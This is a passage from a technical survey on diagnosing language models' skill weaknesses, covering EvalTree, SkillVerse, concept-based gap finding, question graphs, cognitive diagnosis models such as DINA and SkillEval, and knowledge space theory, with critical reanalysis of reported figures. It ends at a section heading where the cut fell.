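To test whether EvalTree's list of weaknesses helps improve a model, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 new questions and answers aimed at those weaknesses, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Its accuracy on held-out MATH items rose from 48.7% to more than 52%, a gain about 2.5 times as large as that from training on the same number of general mathematics questions. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems in Python, a DeepSeek coding model improved from 29.2% to 36.9%.

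In both cases, the gain was larger than with questions based on TextDiff's or QualEval's lists, and slightly larger than with real questions from the benchmark, which Zeng and colleagues had expected to have an unfair advantage. They call the experiments a proof of concept, and the models were small. No comparison group trained on questions modelled on randomly chosen failures, so some of the gain may come from practising harder questions rather than from knowing which skills were weak.

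### When a weak node is not the model's fault

In Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 of these requests and used the votes to rank 64 models at each node. The small models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 at the node for "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication" on sensitive matters.

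To explain the anomaly in the tree, the researchers had to read the requests, and they found that many asked for toxic content. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node, compared with 4.7% overall, and probably missed others. When the filter flagged only one of two answers as toxic, voters preferred that answer 86.8% of the time at this node, compared with 50.9% overall. GPT-4 had refused toxic requests, as its developers intended, and lost votes as a result.

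A node can also look weak because its items are hard for every model. If a model gets 30% of a node's items right and every other model gets 10%, EvalTree will report the node as a weakness even though the model does better on it than the others. *TIDE* (2026) proposes a tree that separates items that are hard for all models from those that expose a weakness in a particular one.

Different models often fail the same tasks. *FailureScope* (2026) pools 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and classes 1,253 of them as hard for leading models. All of those models failed 836 of the hard tasks, and only some failed the other 417. In a later test of EvalTree on MATH, using the strictest threshold, the first weakness listed was the same for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, two models from different companies. It covered functions, sequences and recursive reasoning, which may simply be a hard part of the benchmark.

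### Grouping judgements instead of questions

EvalTree gives each item one skill and one result. That works for a mathematics problem, but a reply to an open-ended request can succeed in some ways and fail in others. *SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a ten-day family itinerary of cities in Eastern Europe, written in a tone that appeals to teenagers. A model may suggest the right number of cities but choose one in the wrong region and write too formally.

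SkillVerse therefore groups judgements about answers. A language model compares two models' replies and writes a critique, with ordinary programs checking things like word counts and format. The method breaks each critique into single judgements of the form "model A failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe". It embeds only the task named in each judgement, then builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two closest groups. Cutting the tree near the top gives a few broad skills, and cutting it lower gives many narrow ones. A model's score for a skill is the share of favourable judgements in that group.

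Tian and colleagues applied this to Chatbot Arena requests and to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo and better at most kinds of programming, but scored 6.1 points lower on writing database queries and 9.1 points lower on processing files. Within the Gemini, Llama and Claude families, larger models did better on more than 95% of the skills. The exceptions mostly involved strict instructions, such as keeping to a word count or avoiding certain phrases.

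They also tested whether the scores could predict failures on new tasks. They gave GPT-4o the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and had it propose tasks that Gemini should do badly on. People then wrote 150 prompts for each selected task. Gemini succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 77% on tasks that GPT-4o had proposed without seeing the scores. (The paper's abstract calls 55% the success rate of the predictions, but it is Gemini's success rate, so a lower figure means better predictions.) GPT-4o used the scores to predict correctly that Gemini would struggle to include or avoid words according to logical rules, which Gemini did successfully only 15% of the time. When GPT-4o hadn't seen the scores, it wrongly expected Gemini to struggle to present two opposing opinions, a task on which Gemini succeeded 98% of the time.

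This is stronger evidence than a list of low scores, since the predicted tasks were not in the original data. The scores are less certain. When GPT-4o redid the critiques made by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the main judge, the two sets of judgements correlated at only 0.65, so some of the small differences between the tested models may depend on the choice of judge.

Other evaluators group the criteria that graders use to mark answers. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, found one group of criteria on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.76. *CRAFT* (2026) arranged 20,443 prompt-criterion pairs in a six-level tree. It argues that analysis at one fixed level may split a broad weakness or merge several narrow ones.

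### Concepts inside the model

The trees described so far depend on a language model's description of what an item or answer involves. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the tested model's internal activity as it processes the item. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, converts this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature, or "concept", based on texts that activate it strongly. The list for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 concepts.

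A model's score for a concept is an average of its results, weighted by how active the concept was on each item:

score = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where mᵢ is the result on item i and sᵢ is the concept's average activity per word or part of a word. Suppose a concept has activities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three items, and the model fails the first and solves the other two. Its accuracy is 67%, but its score for the concept is 0.4. One item can count towards many concepts, and one concept can draw on items from many benchmarks.

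On ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored highly for concepts such as looping through sequences in a program and expressing a commitment to help. Its lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, historical dates, and checking for palindromes.

The same data show what a benchmark leaves out. Of the concepts in Llama's list, 314 were missing from all ten benchmarks, including several about the assistant explaining its own limitations. Using another model's concepts, Bohacek and colleagues noticed apparent gaps in MMLU's history coverage, and a search confirmed that it had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. A tree built only from a benchmark's own items cannot reveal a missing topic in this way.

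The scores for weak concepts are harder to interpret. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly just because it is active on the hardest items. Some labels also give little information about ability. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, two of the lowest-scoring concepts for Qwen3-4B were "truth" and "prepositions".

Qwen3-4B scored low on the concept of foreign languages and names, so Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic problem about two people to test this weakness. They ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model solved it eight times without the names and three times with them. This is weak evidence of a problem with foreign names, though Bohacek and colleagues call it direct evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and they used only one problem. They also didn't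 test English names, so any names might have had the same effect.

### Maps of similar questions

A tree puts each question in one branch, even if it has much in common with questions in other branches, while a map, or graph, can link any two questions directly. *LG-Bench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a map from 10,200 multiple-choice questions on medicine, biology and chemistry. Language models wrote the questions from recent journal articles, and experts checked them.

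A language model lists the keywords in each question, and an embedding model measures how close the keywords are in meaning. To compare two questions, the program matches each keyword to the closest one in the other question. It then combines the average closeness of all the matches with the closeness of the few strongest to get a similarity score. If the score is above 0.4, the program links the questions and uses the score as the weight of the link.

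Sun and colleagues then ask whether a model's right answers occur together. A question's coherence is the model's weighted accuracy on that question and its neighbours. The Global Coherence Score (GCS) is the summed coherence of the questions the model answered correctly, divided by the total number of questions.

For example, a test might have eight questions in two groups of four, with links of equal weight between all questions in the same group. One model gets all four questions right in one group and none in the other. Each of its right answers has a coherence of 1, so its GCS is 4/8, or 50%. Another model gets two questions right in each group. Each of its right answers has a coherence of 0.5, so its GCS is 2/8, or 25%. Both models have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first has a clear gap in its knowledge.

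On the real benchmark, GCS adds almost no information beyond accuracy. If errors fall at random, a model that gets one question right is about as likely to get the neighbouring questions right as any others, so GCS is roughly the square of accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy was 91.0%, which squared is 82.8%, and its GCS was 83.1%. Llama 3 8B's squared accuracy was 54.4%, and its GCS was 55.0%. For every model that Sun and colleagues tested, overall GCS was within 0.7 percentage points of squared accuracy.

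GCS reportedly agreed closely with human ratings of the models' reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But GCS puts the models in nearly the same order as accuracy does, so accuracy would probably agree with the ratings about as well.

The neighbourhoods may be too large to show clusters of errors. The average question has 586 neighbours, about 6% of the benchmark. A stricter threshold cut that average to about 257 and raised Llama 3 8B's GCS to 55.8%, which is 1.4 points above its squared accuracy. Errors may therefore cluster more among closely related questions.

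A second measure, the Knowledge Balance Score (KBS), is the variance of coherence across the map, with coherence in percentage points. A high KBS means that the model does much better in some areas than in others. Training Llama 3 8B on medical texts made its medical knowledge more even, lowering its KBS there from 35.7 to 25.6, but made its chemistry knowledge slightly less even, raising its KBS from 28.0 to 30.8. A model can also have a low KBS because it does badly everywhere. BioMedLM, an older medical model, got only 24% of the questions right but had a lower KBS than GPT-4o (5.3 against 6.2).

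### Kinds, similarities and prerequisites

Trees and maps of skills can represent three kinds of relation between skills. These are easy to confuse because two skills may be related in more than one way.

| Relation | Example | What it implies about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Is a kind of | Long division is a kind of arithmetic. | Errors in long division lower the arithmetic score. |
| Is similar to | Long division is similar to dividing polynomials. | A model that fails one will often fail the other. |
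| Is needed for | Subtraction is needed for long division. | Poor subtraction causes errors in long division. |

"Is similar to" applies in both directions, while "is a kind of" and "is needed for" apply in only one. Long division is a kind of arithmetic, but not the other way around. Subtraction is needed for long division, but a model may be able to subtract without being able to do long division.

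EvalTree presents its nodes as kinds of skill but forms them by similarity. K-means groups phrases with similar meanings, and a language model then writes a broader phrase to cover each group, so the result may not be a true hierarchy of kinds. *COMPREHEND* (2026) instead builds its hierarchy on entailment, where one statement follows from another. For example, "this item requires long division" entails "this item requires arithmetic", but not the reverse.

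LG-Bench and FailureScope define similarity differently: the first links questions with similar keywords, and the second groups tasks by which models solve them. The two groupings can disagree because different models may solve two tasks on the same topic, as the BigCodeBench results showed.

None of these methods records which skills depend on which others. Suppose a model answers 90% of the multiplication questions under a tree's arithmetic node correctly, but only 30% of those on subtraction and 20% of those on long division. The tree correctly identifies two weak skills. If poor subtraction causes the long division errors, training the model on subtraction may fix both. If the model also does not know the steps of long division, it needs training on both. The tree would show the same accuracies in either case, with the two skills on separate branches and no link between them.

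A similarity link between subtraction and long division would show only that weaknesses in the two tend to occur together. To learn which skill depends on the other, evaluators need different evidence, such as whether any model can do long division without being able to subtract, or whether the model being tested can do long division when someone supplies the subtractions.

The same question arises with a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On MATH, EvalTree reported that it was weak at applying Vieta's formulas. Bohacek and colleagues' method gave it a low score for the concept "multi-digit numbers". If the model knows the formulas but makes mistakes with large numbers, its developers should train it on arithmetic, and more practice with polynomials would help little. Large numbers may also simply appear more often in hard problems. Bohacek and colleagues call the two results complementary,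 but neither shows which weakness, if either, causes the other.

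## Estimating which skills a model has mastered

Most benchmark items require more than one skill, so one wrong answer to a long division problem can't show whether a language model is unable to subtract or unable to follow the procedure. Cognitive diagnosis models, which psychologists developed for school tests, reduce this uncertainty by using the answers to many items that require different combinations of skills.

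### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

A cognitive diagnosis model starts from a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it does not. For example:

| Item | Subtraction | Steps of long division |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract one number from another | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Put the steps of a long division in order | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Carry out a long division | 1 | 1 |

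*Curriculum Brain* (2026), a paper on diagnosing what students know, traces the Q-matrix to work by Tatsuoka in 1983, and a common diagnosis model called DINA to Junker and Sijtsma in 2001. DINA assumes that a test-taker has either mastered a skill or not. Let αₖ be 1 if the test-taker has mastered skill k and 0 otherwise, and let qₖ be the item's entry for that skill. Then

η = α₁^q₁ · α₂^q₂ · …

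A skill that the item does not require contributes a factor of 1. So η is 1 if the test-taker has mastered every required skill, and 0 if even one is missing. The probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η).

The slip, s, is the chance that a test-taker with all the skills a question requires gets it wrong. The guess, g, is the chance that a test-taker who lacks at least one of those skills gets it right.

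Suppose that s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 for all three items, and that a model gets item 1 right and items 2 and 3 wrong. There are four possible patterns of mastery, and each gives these answers a different probability:

| Mastered | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Subtraction only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| Steps only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
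| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

If the four patterns were equally likely before the test, dividing each product by their sum gives the probability of each pattern after it. The probability is 79% for "subtraction only" and 18% for "neither". The wrong answer to item 3 alone would give each of the first three patterns a probability of 32%, so distinguishing them requires the other two items.

Three items can still leave a lot of doubt. If the model got items 1 and 2 right and item 3 wrong, "subtraction only" and "steps only" would each have a probability of 36%, and "both" would have 20%. Real applications use more items per skill and have to estimate the slip and guess rates from the answers of many models.

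### When one skill can make up for another

Under DINA, a model that doesn't know the steps of long division has a 20% chance on item 3, however good it is at subtraction. Multidimensional item response theory (IRT) usually makes the opposite assumption. It extends one-dimensional IRT by giving each model several abilities and adding them up:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights on those abilities, and d sets the item's difficulty. With both weights at 1 and d at 0, a model with abilities of 1 and 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly. So does a model with abilities of 3 and −1, because its strength in one skill offsets its weakness in the other.

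DINA therefore suits tasks in which every step must succeed, while the additive formula suits questions that a model can answer in more than one way, such as by recalling a fact or by working it out. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, give one real item as an example of each kind. The first is a puzzle about people trading books, which requires keeping track of both the order of events and the objects. The second asks for text that meets a word limit, and its Q-matrix row also lists a skill in writing Urdu dialogue. They grouped models by estimated mastery and compared the groups' accuracy:

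| Item | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Word limit | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

Neither rule fits the first item exactly. Under DINA, the last three groups should have the same accuracy. An additive formula fitted to those three groups would predict 56% for models with both skills, well below the actual 74%. Arda and colleagues describe the second item as one where either skill is enough, but 42% accuracy is too low to fit that description. The groups may also differ in general ability.

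### Who writes the Q-matrix

*Curriculum Brain* says the main obstacle to using these models widely is building the Q-matrix by hand. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, built one by hand for finance. Three annotators, an associate professor and two students, wrote 210 questions in Chinese, three for each of 70 concepts from the certified public accountant exam. The researchers tested 30 language models and estimated their mastery of each concept with FinCDM, a method that approximates the answers and the Q-matrix as products of smaller tables.

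GLM-4 mastered the most concepts (40) with an accuracy of 63%, while a version of Doubao mastered 34 with 84%. Kuang and colleagues take such differences as a sign that accuracy hides how knowledge is distributed. But if errors fell at random, Doubao would get all three questions on a concept right for 0.84³, or 59%, of the concepts, which is about 41, and GLM-4 would do so for about 18. The counts may therefore reflect the estimation method as much as the models' knowledge. Three questions per concept are also very few, since a model with a 60% success rate on a concept will get all three right 22% of the time.

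For larger benchmarks, researchers use language models to write the Q-matrix. Arda and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to list the skills needed for 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. The model produced 13,276 different phrases, which a clustering program merged into 100 skills. Each item requires 1.5 of these skills on average.

The SkillEval method uses the answers of 3,811 language models to estimate each model's mastery of each skill on a scale from 0 to 1. For each skill an item requires, it compares the model's mastery with the item's difficulty, and a small neural network learns how the skills combine. The network's weights can't be negative, so greater mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success. SkillEval estimates difficulty from an item's text, so it can make predictions about items that no model has answered.

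*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar network but involved experts more closely. It defined 35 mathematical abilities: 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 cognitive abilities, such as diagnosing errors. Experts reviewed the whole list and spot-checked a tenth of the labels a language model gave the test items. The study then estimated the abilities of 41 models from their results on three mathematics tests.

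### Letting the answers correct the Q-matrix

A third approach treats the Q-matrix as a draft. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied DINA to 2,765 models' answers to 903 of the hardest MATH problems. They first clustered embeddings of the problems and their solutions into 28 groups and treated each group as a skill, so the draft assigned one skill to each problem.

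With 28 skills, DINA allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, patterns of mastery, too many to compare one by one as in the two-skill example. The program therefore goes through every model-skill pair and every problem-skill pair, redrawing one entry at a time at random according to how well its two possible values fit the answers. Each draft Q-matrix entry starts with a 90% probability of being correct, so overturning it takes strong evidence from the answers. The program then re-estimates the slips and guesses and repeats the process.

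One problem asks for the smallest distance between a curve and the origin. The draft listed only a skill about the range of functions. Based on the answers, the program added equation solving, which the solution requires. Such corrections are plausible, but Liu and colleagues discuss only selected cases.

The fitted values show that "mastery" can fall well short of reliable success on hard problems. Models with all the required skills still failed about half the time, while models without them succeeded 15% of the time. One right answer therefore multiplies the odds that a model has the skills by about 3, and one wrong answer reduces those odds by only about 40%.

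Ranking the models by average mastery across the 28 skills gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Any new information must therefore come from differences between skills. For example, models built on DeepSeek averaged 0.58 mastery for common divisors and multiples, but only 0.20 for vector operations.

### Whether a profile predicts new answers

A profile of real skills should help to predict which new items a model will solve. FinCDM's reported results do not test this. Its predictions matched the answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.987, but it had used those same answers to make its estimates. (AUC, by which Zhou and colleagues also judged ADeLe's predictions, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 at best.)

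Zhang and colleagues estimated models' abilities from 90% of a test and predicted whether they would answer the hidden items correctly, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89. When they used one test to predict another, the AUC was 0.77 to 0.86. Predictions from overall accuracy and from one-dimensional IRT both had an AUC of 0.5, but these baselines could not have scored higher, because they gave all unseen items the same difficulty and therefore the same chance of success. The comparison shows that skill labels help identify hard items, but it doesn't show whether differences between the models' profiles matter.

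SkillEval's results suggest that differences between models' skill profiles matter little for predicting single answers. Arda and colleagues first gave 200 new models the same average profile, which predicted their answers with an AUC of 0.682. When they instead estimated each model's own profile from 7,618 of its answers, the AUC rose to only 0.693. Nearly all of the predictive power came from item difficulty.

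SkillEval also did worse at this than some methods without named skills. On unseen items, its AUC was 0.72, against 0.75 for IRTNet, which describes each model by hundreds of unnamed dimensions. On familiar items with only some answers hidden, one-dimensional IRT did best, with 0.86 against SkillEval's 0.82. Arda and colleagues attribute this to one-dimensional IRT learning a separate difficulty for every item.

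The profiles were more useful for comparing models. SkillEval's predicted scores on MATH had a correlation of 0.977 with the real scores, compared with 0.852 for IRTNet's predictions. The researchers also used SkillEval as a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question. Its choices were right 65.7% of the time, while IRTNet's were right 63.1% of the time and the strongest model alone 61.6%. A second version of the router picked the model that needed the least computation among those likely to succeed. It matched the strongest model's accuracy with a quarter of the computation.

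This advantage did not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of test. When Arda and colleagues left IFEval and MuSR out of the training data, the models the router chose answered 41.0% of IFEval items correctly, compared with 43.7% for picking models at random and 73.1% for always using the strongest model.

Their most demanding test asked whether the profile adds anything to simpler scores. For each skill, they checked whether models with higher estimated mastery did better on hidden items than their other results would predict:

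| Results already taken into account | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 |

Even the first figure is partly an effect of the benchmarks, since it was still 0.22 when the researchers shuffled items among the skills within each benchmark. The profile contains information that a total score lacks, but someone who already has the accuracy on each subtask would learn almost nothing more from it about how a model will do on a particular skill.

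Estimating a model's skill profile also takes more answers than estimating its benchmark scores. With 20 well-chosen answers from a new model, SkillEval predicted its benchmark scores with an average error of 6.1 points, about as well as with 100 random answers. The skill estimates from those 20 answers correlated at only 0.42 with estimates from all the answers, and the correlation rose to 0.66 with 500 answers.

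### Dimensions without a Q-matrix

Multidimensional IRT can also infer abilities without skill labels. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, applied it to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

The method can show that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and not at all with safety. A model may fail its question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi because it loses track of who is who. On WMDP, models score higher for lacking dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent. Models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower on it (a correlation of −0.89).

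BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden answers, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Some of this gain must come from accounting for question difficulty, which one-dimensional IRT would also capture. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on hidden questions. Ai2 also points out that the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. With only two dimensions, a developer can't tell whether a model is unable to subtract or doesn't know the steps of long division.

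### Impairing abilities inside a model

All these methods infer what an item requires from its text or from patterns of answers. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, instead damaged a model and measured how much its scores fell. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. The method then has three steps:

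1. Using the questions for one ability, estimate how much each of the tested model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) affects its errors.
2. Set the most important 1.024% of the weights to zero, considering only the layers that process each word separately.
3. Run the damaged model on ordinary benchmarks and compare its scores with the original's.

They express the loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

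impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score).

Llama 3.1 8B solved 77.3% of the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. Its score fell to 74.2% without its "quantitative reasoning" weights and to 73.5% without its "contextual recall" weights. Dividing each drop by the original score gives impacts of 0.04 and 0.05. GSM8K depended most on recall of facts and on understanding how things in a text relate to each other. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction.

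Kim and colleagues tested what a particular model uses, whereas a Q-matrix written by a language model records what each item seems to require and is the same for every model tested. The two can disagree without either being wrong, because a model may solve a problem in a way that the problem's text does not suggest. The experiment also gives results for whole benchmarks, while a Q-matrix covers single items.

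The weak point is the link between weights and abilities. Ten experts matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time, so the questions look right. But the weights that matter for questions about quantities may also help with reading or with choosing among four options. If removing a model's "quantitative" weights barely lowers its score on an arithmetic test, the method may have found the wrong weights.

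Some of the other findings are also weak. Damaging certain abilities raised LogiQA scores by 1 to 2 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant abilities interfering, but changes this small could be due to chance. They also report that the profiles of three models had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat anything above 0.5 as agreement, but two sets of ten random numbers would typically score above 0.6 on the same measure.

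### When the answers cannot determine the profile

The main objection to skill profiles is that different profiles may explain the same answers equally well. Statisticians call a profile identifiable if this can't happen. Suppose the test in the first example consisted only of items like item 3, which need both subtraction and the steps of long division. A model that lacks subtraction, the steps, or both would have a 20% chance of answering each item correctly, so adding more such items would not distinguish the three cases.

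*The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) sets out what DINA needs to avoid this. Each skill must have at least one item that requires only that skill, and at least three items in total that require it. The three-item example meets only the first condition, but works because the slips and guesses are already known. If the Q-matrix itself is unknown, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that a test of K skills needs at least K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 items, with the logarithm rounded up, which is 34 items for 28 skills. Large benchmarks easily have that many items, but may still lack the kinds of items needed for each skill. In SkillEval, 36 of the 100 skills have fewer than ten items each.

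Skills can also occur together in the models, whereas the 2018 result assumes that every combination of skills exists among the test-takers. If the models that can subtract are exactly the ones that know the steps of long division, a Q-matrix that combines the two skills will fit the answers as well as one that separates them. This is a serious problem for language models, because those that score higher on one test usually score higher on others.

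Liu and colleagues cite a mathematical guarantee that methods like theirs find the right profiles as the data grow. The guarantee assumes that no combination of skills is too rare, but 2,765 models can't cover 268 million combinations. The program still did well in simulations with 30 skills, where most combinations must also have been missing. With 3,000 models, 1,000 items and slip and guess rates of 0.3, it got 98% of the single skills and 61% of the complete profiles right. However, the simulated answers followed the DINA formula exactly, and the slip rate was much lower than the roughly 50% estimated for real models.

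Without a Q-matrix, multidimensional IRT also doesn't determine its dimensions uniquely. Swapping θ₁ with θ₂ for every model and a₁ with a₂ for every item leaves all predictions unchanged, as do many less obvious changes. When Arda and colleagues trained IRTNet several times, its dimensions were unrelated from one run to the next. Even after they aligned the runs as well as possible, the average correlation was at most 0.43. SkillEval's estimates correlated at 0.96 between runs, because the Q-matrix ties each dimension to particular items.

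A useful profile needs that stability, but it is little evidence that the Q-matrix is right, since every run used the same one. A wrong Q-matrix can produce a stable, confident misdiagnosis. Suppose a model has mastered both subtraction and the steps of long division, but misreads the very long numbers in items 1 and 3. It gets only item 2 right, and DINA gives a 79% probability that it knows the steps but can't subtract. DINA can't identify the real cause because reading long numbers isn't in the table.

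Skill labels are uncertain even when they are broad. In *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had two people and four language models classify 43 benchmark tasks by the level of thinking required, such as remembering or analysing, and by the type of knowledge, such as facts or procedures. They compared the people's agreed labels with the models' labels on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.63 for level of thinking and 0.31 for type of knowledge.

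Arda and colleagues had three people check 780 of SkillEval's labels, and the majority accepted 83.6% of them. The three judged only whether an item needs the skills listed, so the check would not reveal a missing skill, such as reading long numbers. Arda and colleagues also generated labels for 2,470 items with and without the solution in view. These two sets overlapped by only 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs without the solution. A language model judge picked each set about half the time, so two quite different lists of skills can look equally good for the same item.

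Predictive performance doesn't show which list of skills is right. When Arda and colleagues varied the number of skills from 50 to 500, SkillEval's AUC on unseen items stayed between 0.716 and 0.721.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether different tests give the same profile. They compared how the models ranked on 19 abilities, each with more than ten items in all three of their tests. For 14 of these abilities, the rank correlation was above 0.5 for every pair of tests. But the rankings would also agree if the models differed only in a single general ability. It would be more informative to check whether a model that is unusually weak at geometry for its overall level in one test is also unusually weak at it in another.

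## Whether models that solve advanced questions also solve their prerequisites

A skill profile shows which skills a model has probably mastered, but not which of them depend on others. A teacher can usually assume that a student who solves quadratic equations can also solve linear ones. If the same held for language models, a right answer to an advanced question would be good evidence that the model could answer many simpler ones, and a model like Z in the earlier example, which was better at compound interest than at addition, would be very rare.

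### Knowledge spaces

The mathematical psychologists Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne founded knowledge space theory in 1985 because they thought test scores were too coarse. The SAT, an American college admission test, gives every student one of 61 values between 200 and 800. Knowledge space theory instead describes a student by a knowledge state, the set of concepts or problem types the student has mastered (Doignon and Falmagne, *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, 2015).

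Not every set can be a knowledge state. Write p ≤ q if p is a prerequisite of q, meaning that nobody masters q without mastering p. A set K is then admissible only if it contains the prerequisites of everything in it:

if q ∈ K and p ≤ q, then p ∈ K.

Take five concepts. Subtraction and multiplication each require addition, powers require multiplication, and long division requires both subtraction and multiplication. Five concepts have 32 possible subsets, but only nine are admissible:

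| Mastered | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Addition |
| Addition | Subtraction, multiplication |
| Addition, subtraction | Multiplication |
| Addition, multiplication | Subtraction, powers |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | Long division, powers |
| Addition, multiplication, powers | Subtraction |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, powers | Long division |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, long division | Powers |
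| All five | Nothing |

The right-hand column lists the outer fringe of each state, the concepts a student could learn next without first learning anything else. Two students who have each mastered three concepts may need different lessons, since one may be ready for long division while the other still has to learn subtraction. But a score of 3 can correspond to only two of the ten possible sets of three concepts, because the prerequisites rule out the other eight.

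The theory works well for people. ALEKS, a teaching system built on it, covers beginning algebra with about 650 problem types and many millions of states. It finds a student's state with 25 to 35 questions, because each answer is evidence about many other problem types. When students try to learn a problem type in their outer fringe, they succeed about 93% of the time.

The full theory also allows more than one route to a concept. In one of Doignon and Falmagne's algebra examples, a student who knows certain basics can learn to graph a line from its equation either after learning to graph simpler functions, or after learning to multiply binomials and divide expressions with exponents. A fixed list of prerequisites, like the one in the five-concept example, can't represent these alternatives.

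### The ETH Zürich study

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) of ETH Zürich applied the theory to language models. They gave eight models 4,118 school mathematics questions from a dataset that also records how 18,066 students answered, and compared the patterns of right answers.

The dataset doesn't show which questions depend on which, so they worked this out from New York State's mathematics standards, which list 480 concepts and the prerequisites among them. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, read each question with its solution and picked the concepts it requires, usually just one. A question i then counts as a prerequisite of a question j if

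for every concept a in i, there is a concept b in j with a ≤ b.

Under this rule, a question on subtraction and multiplication is a prerequisite of a question on long division, but a question on subtraction and telling the time is not, because long division doesn't require telling the time. Cui and colleagues chose a strict rule to avoid false links. However, they define ≤ as a partial order, so every concept counts as a prerequisite of itself. If they applied the rule literally, questions on the same concept are prerequisites of each other, and some links measure consistency within a topic instead of dependence between topics.

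On average, a question has about 16 prerequisites. For each question q that a test-taker answered correctly, the prerequisite satisfaction ratio is the share of its prerequisites that the same test-taker also answered correctly:

PSR(q) = |Pre(q) ∩ K| / |Pre(q)|,

where Pre(q) is the set of prerequisites and K the set of questions answered correctly. There are two ways to average it. Suppose a model solves one question with 4 prerequisites, all of which it also solves, and another with 20 prerequisites, of which it solves 10. The mean of the two ratios is 75%, but pooling the prerequisites gives 14 out of 24, or 58%. A stricter measure is the share of right answers for which the test-taker solved every prerequisite, here 50%.

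| Test-taker | Accuracy | Mean ratio | Pooled ratio | All prerequisites solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 35.3% | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 74.8% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | 82.0% | 82.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.9% | 81.7% | 86.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
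| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 94.2% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

The most accurate model, Qwen3-Next, also solved every prerequisite for 48.2% of the questions it answered correctly. The students did so for 72.7% of the questions they got right, although they were less accurate overall. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented and doesn't follow a human-like structure.

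### What chance would produce

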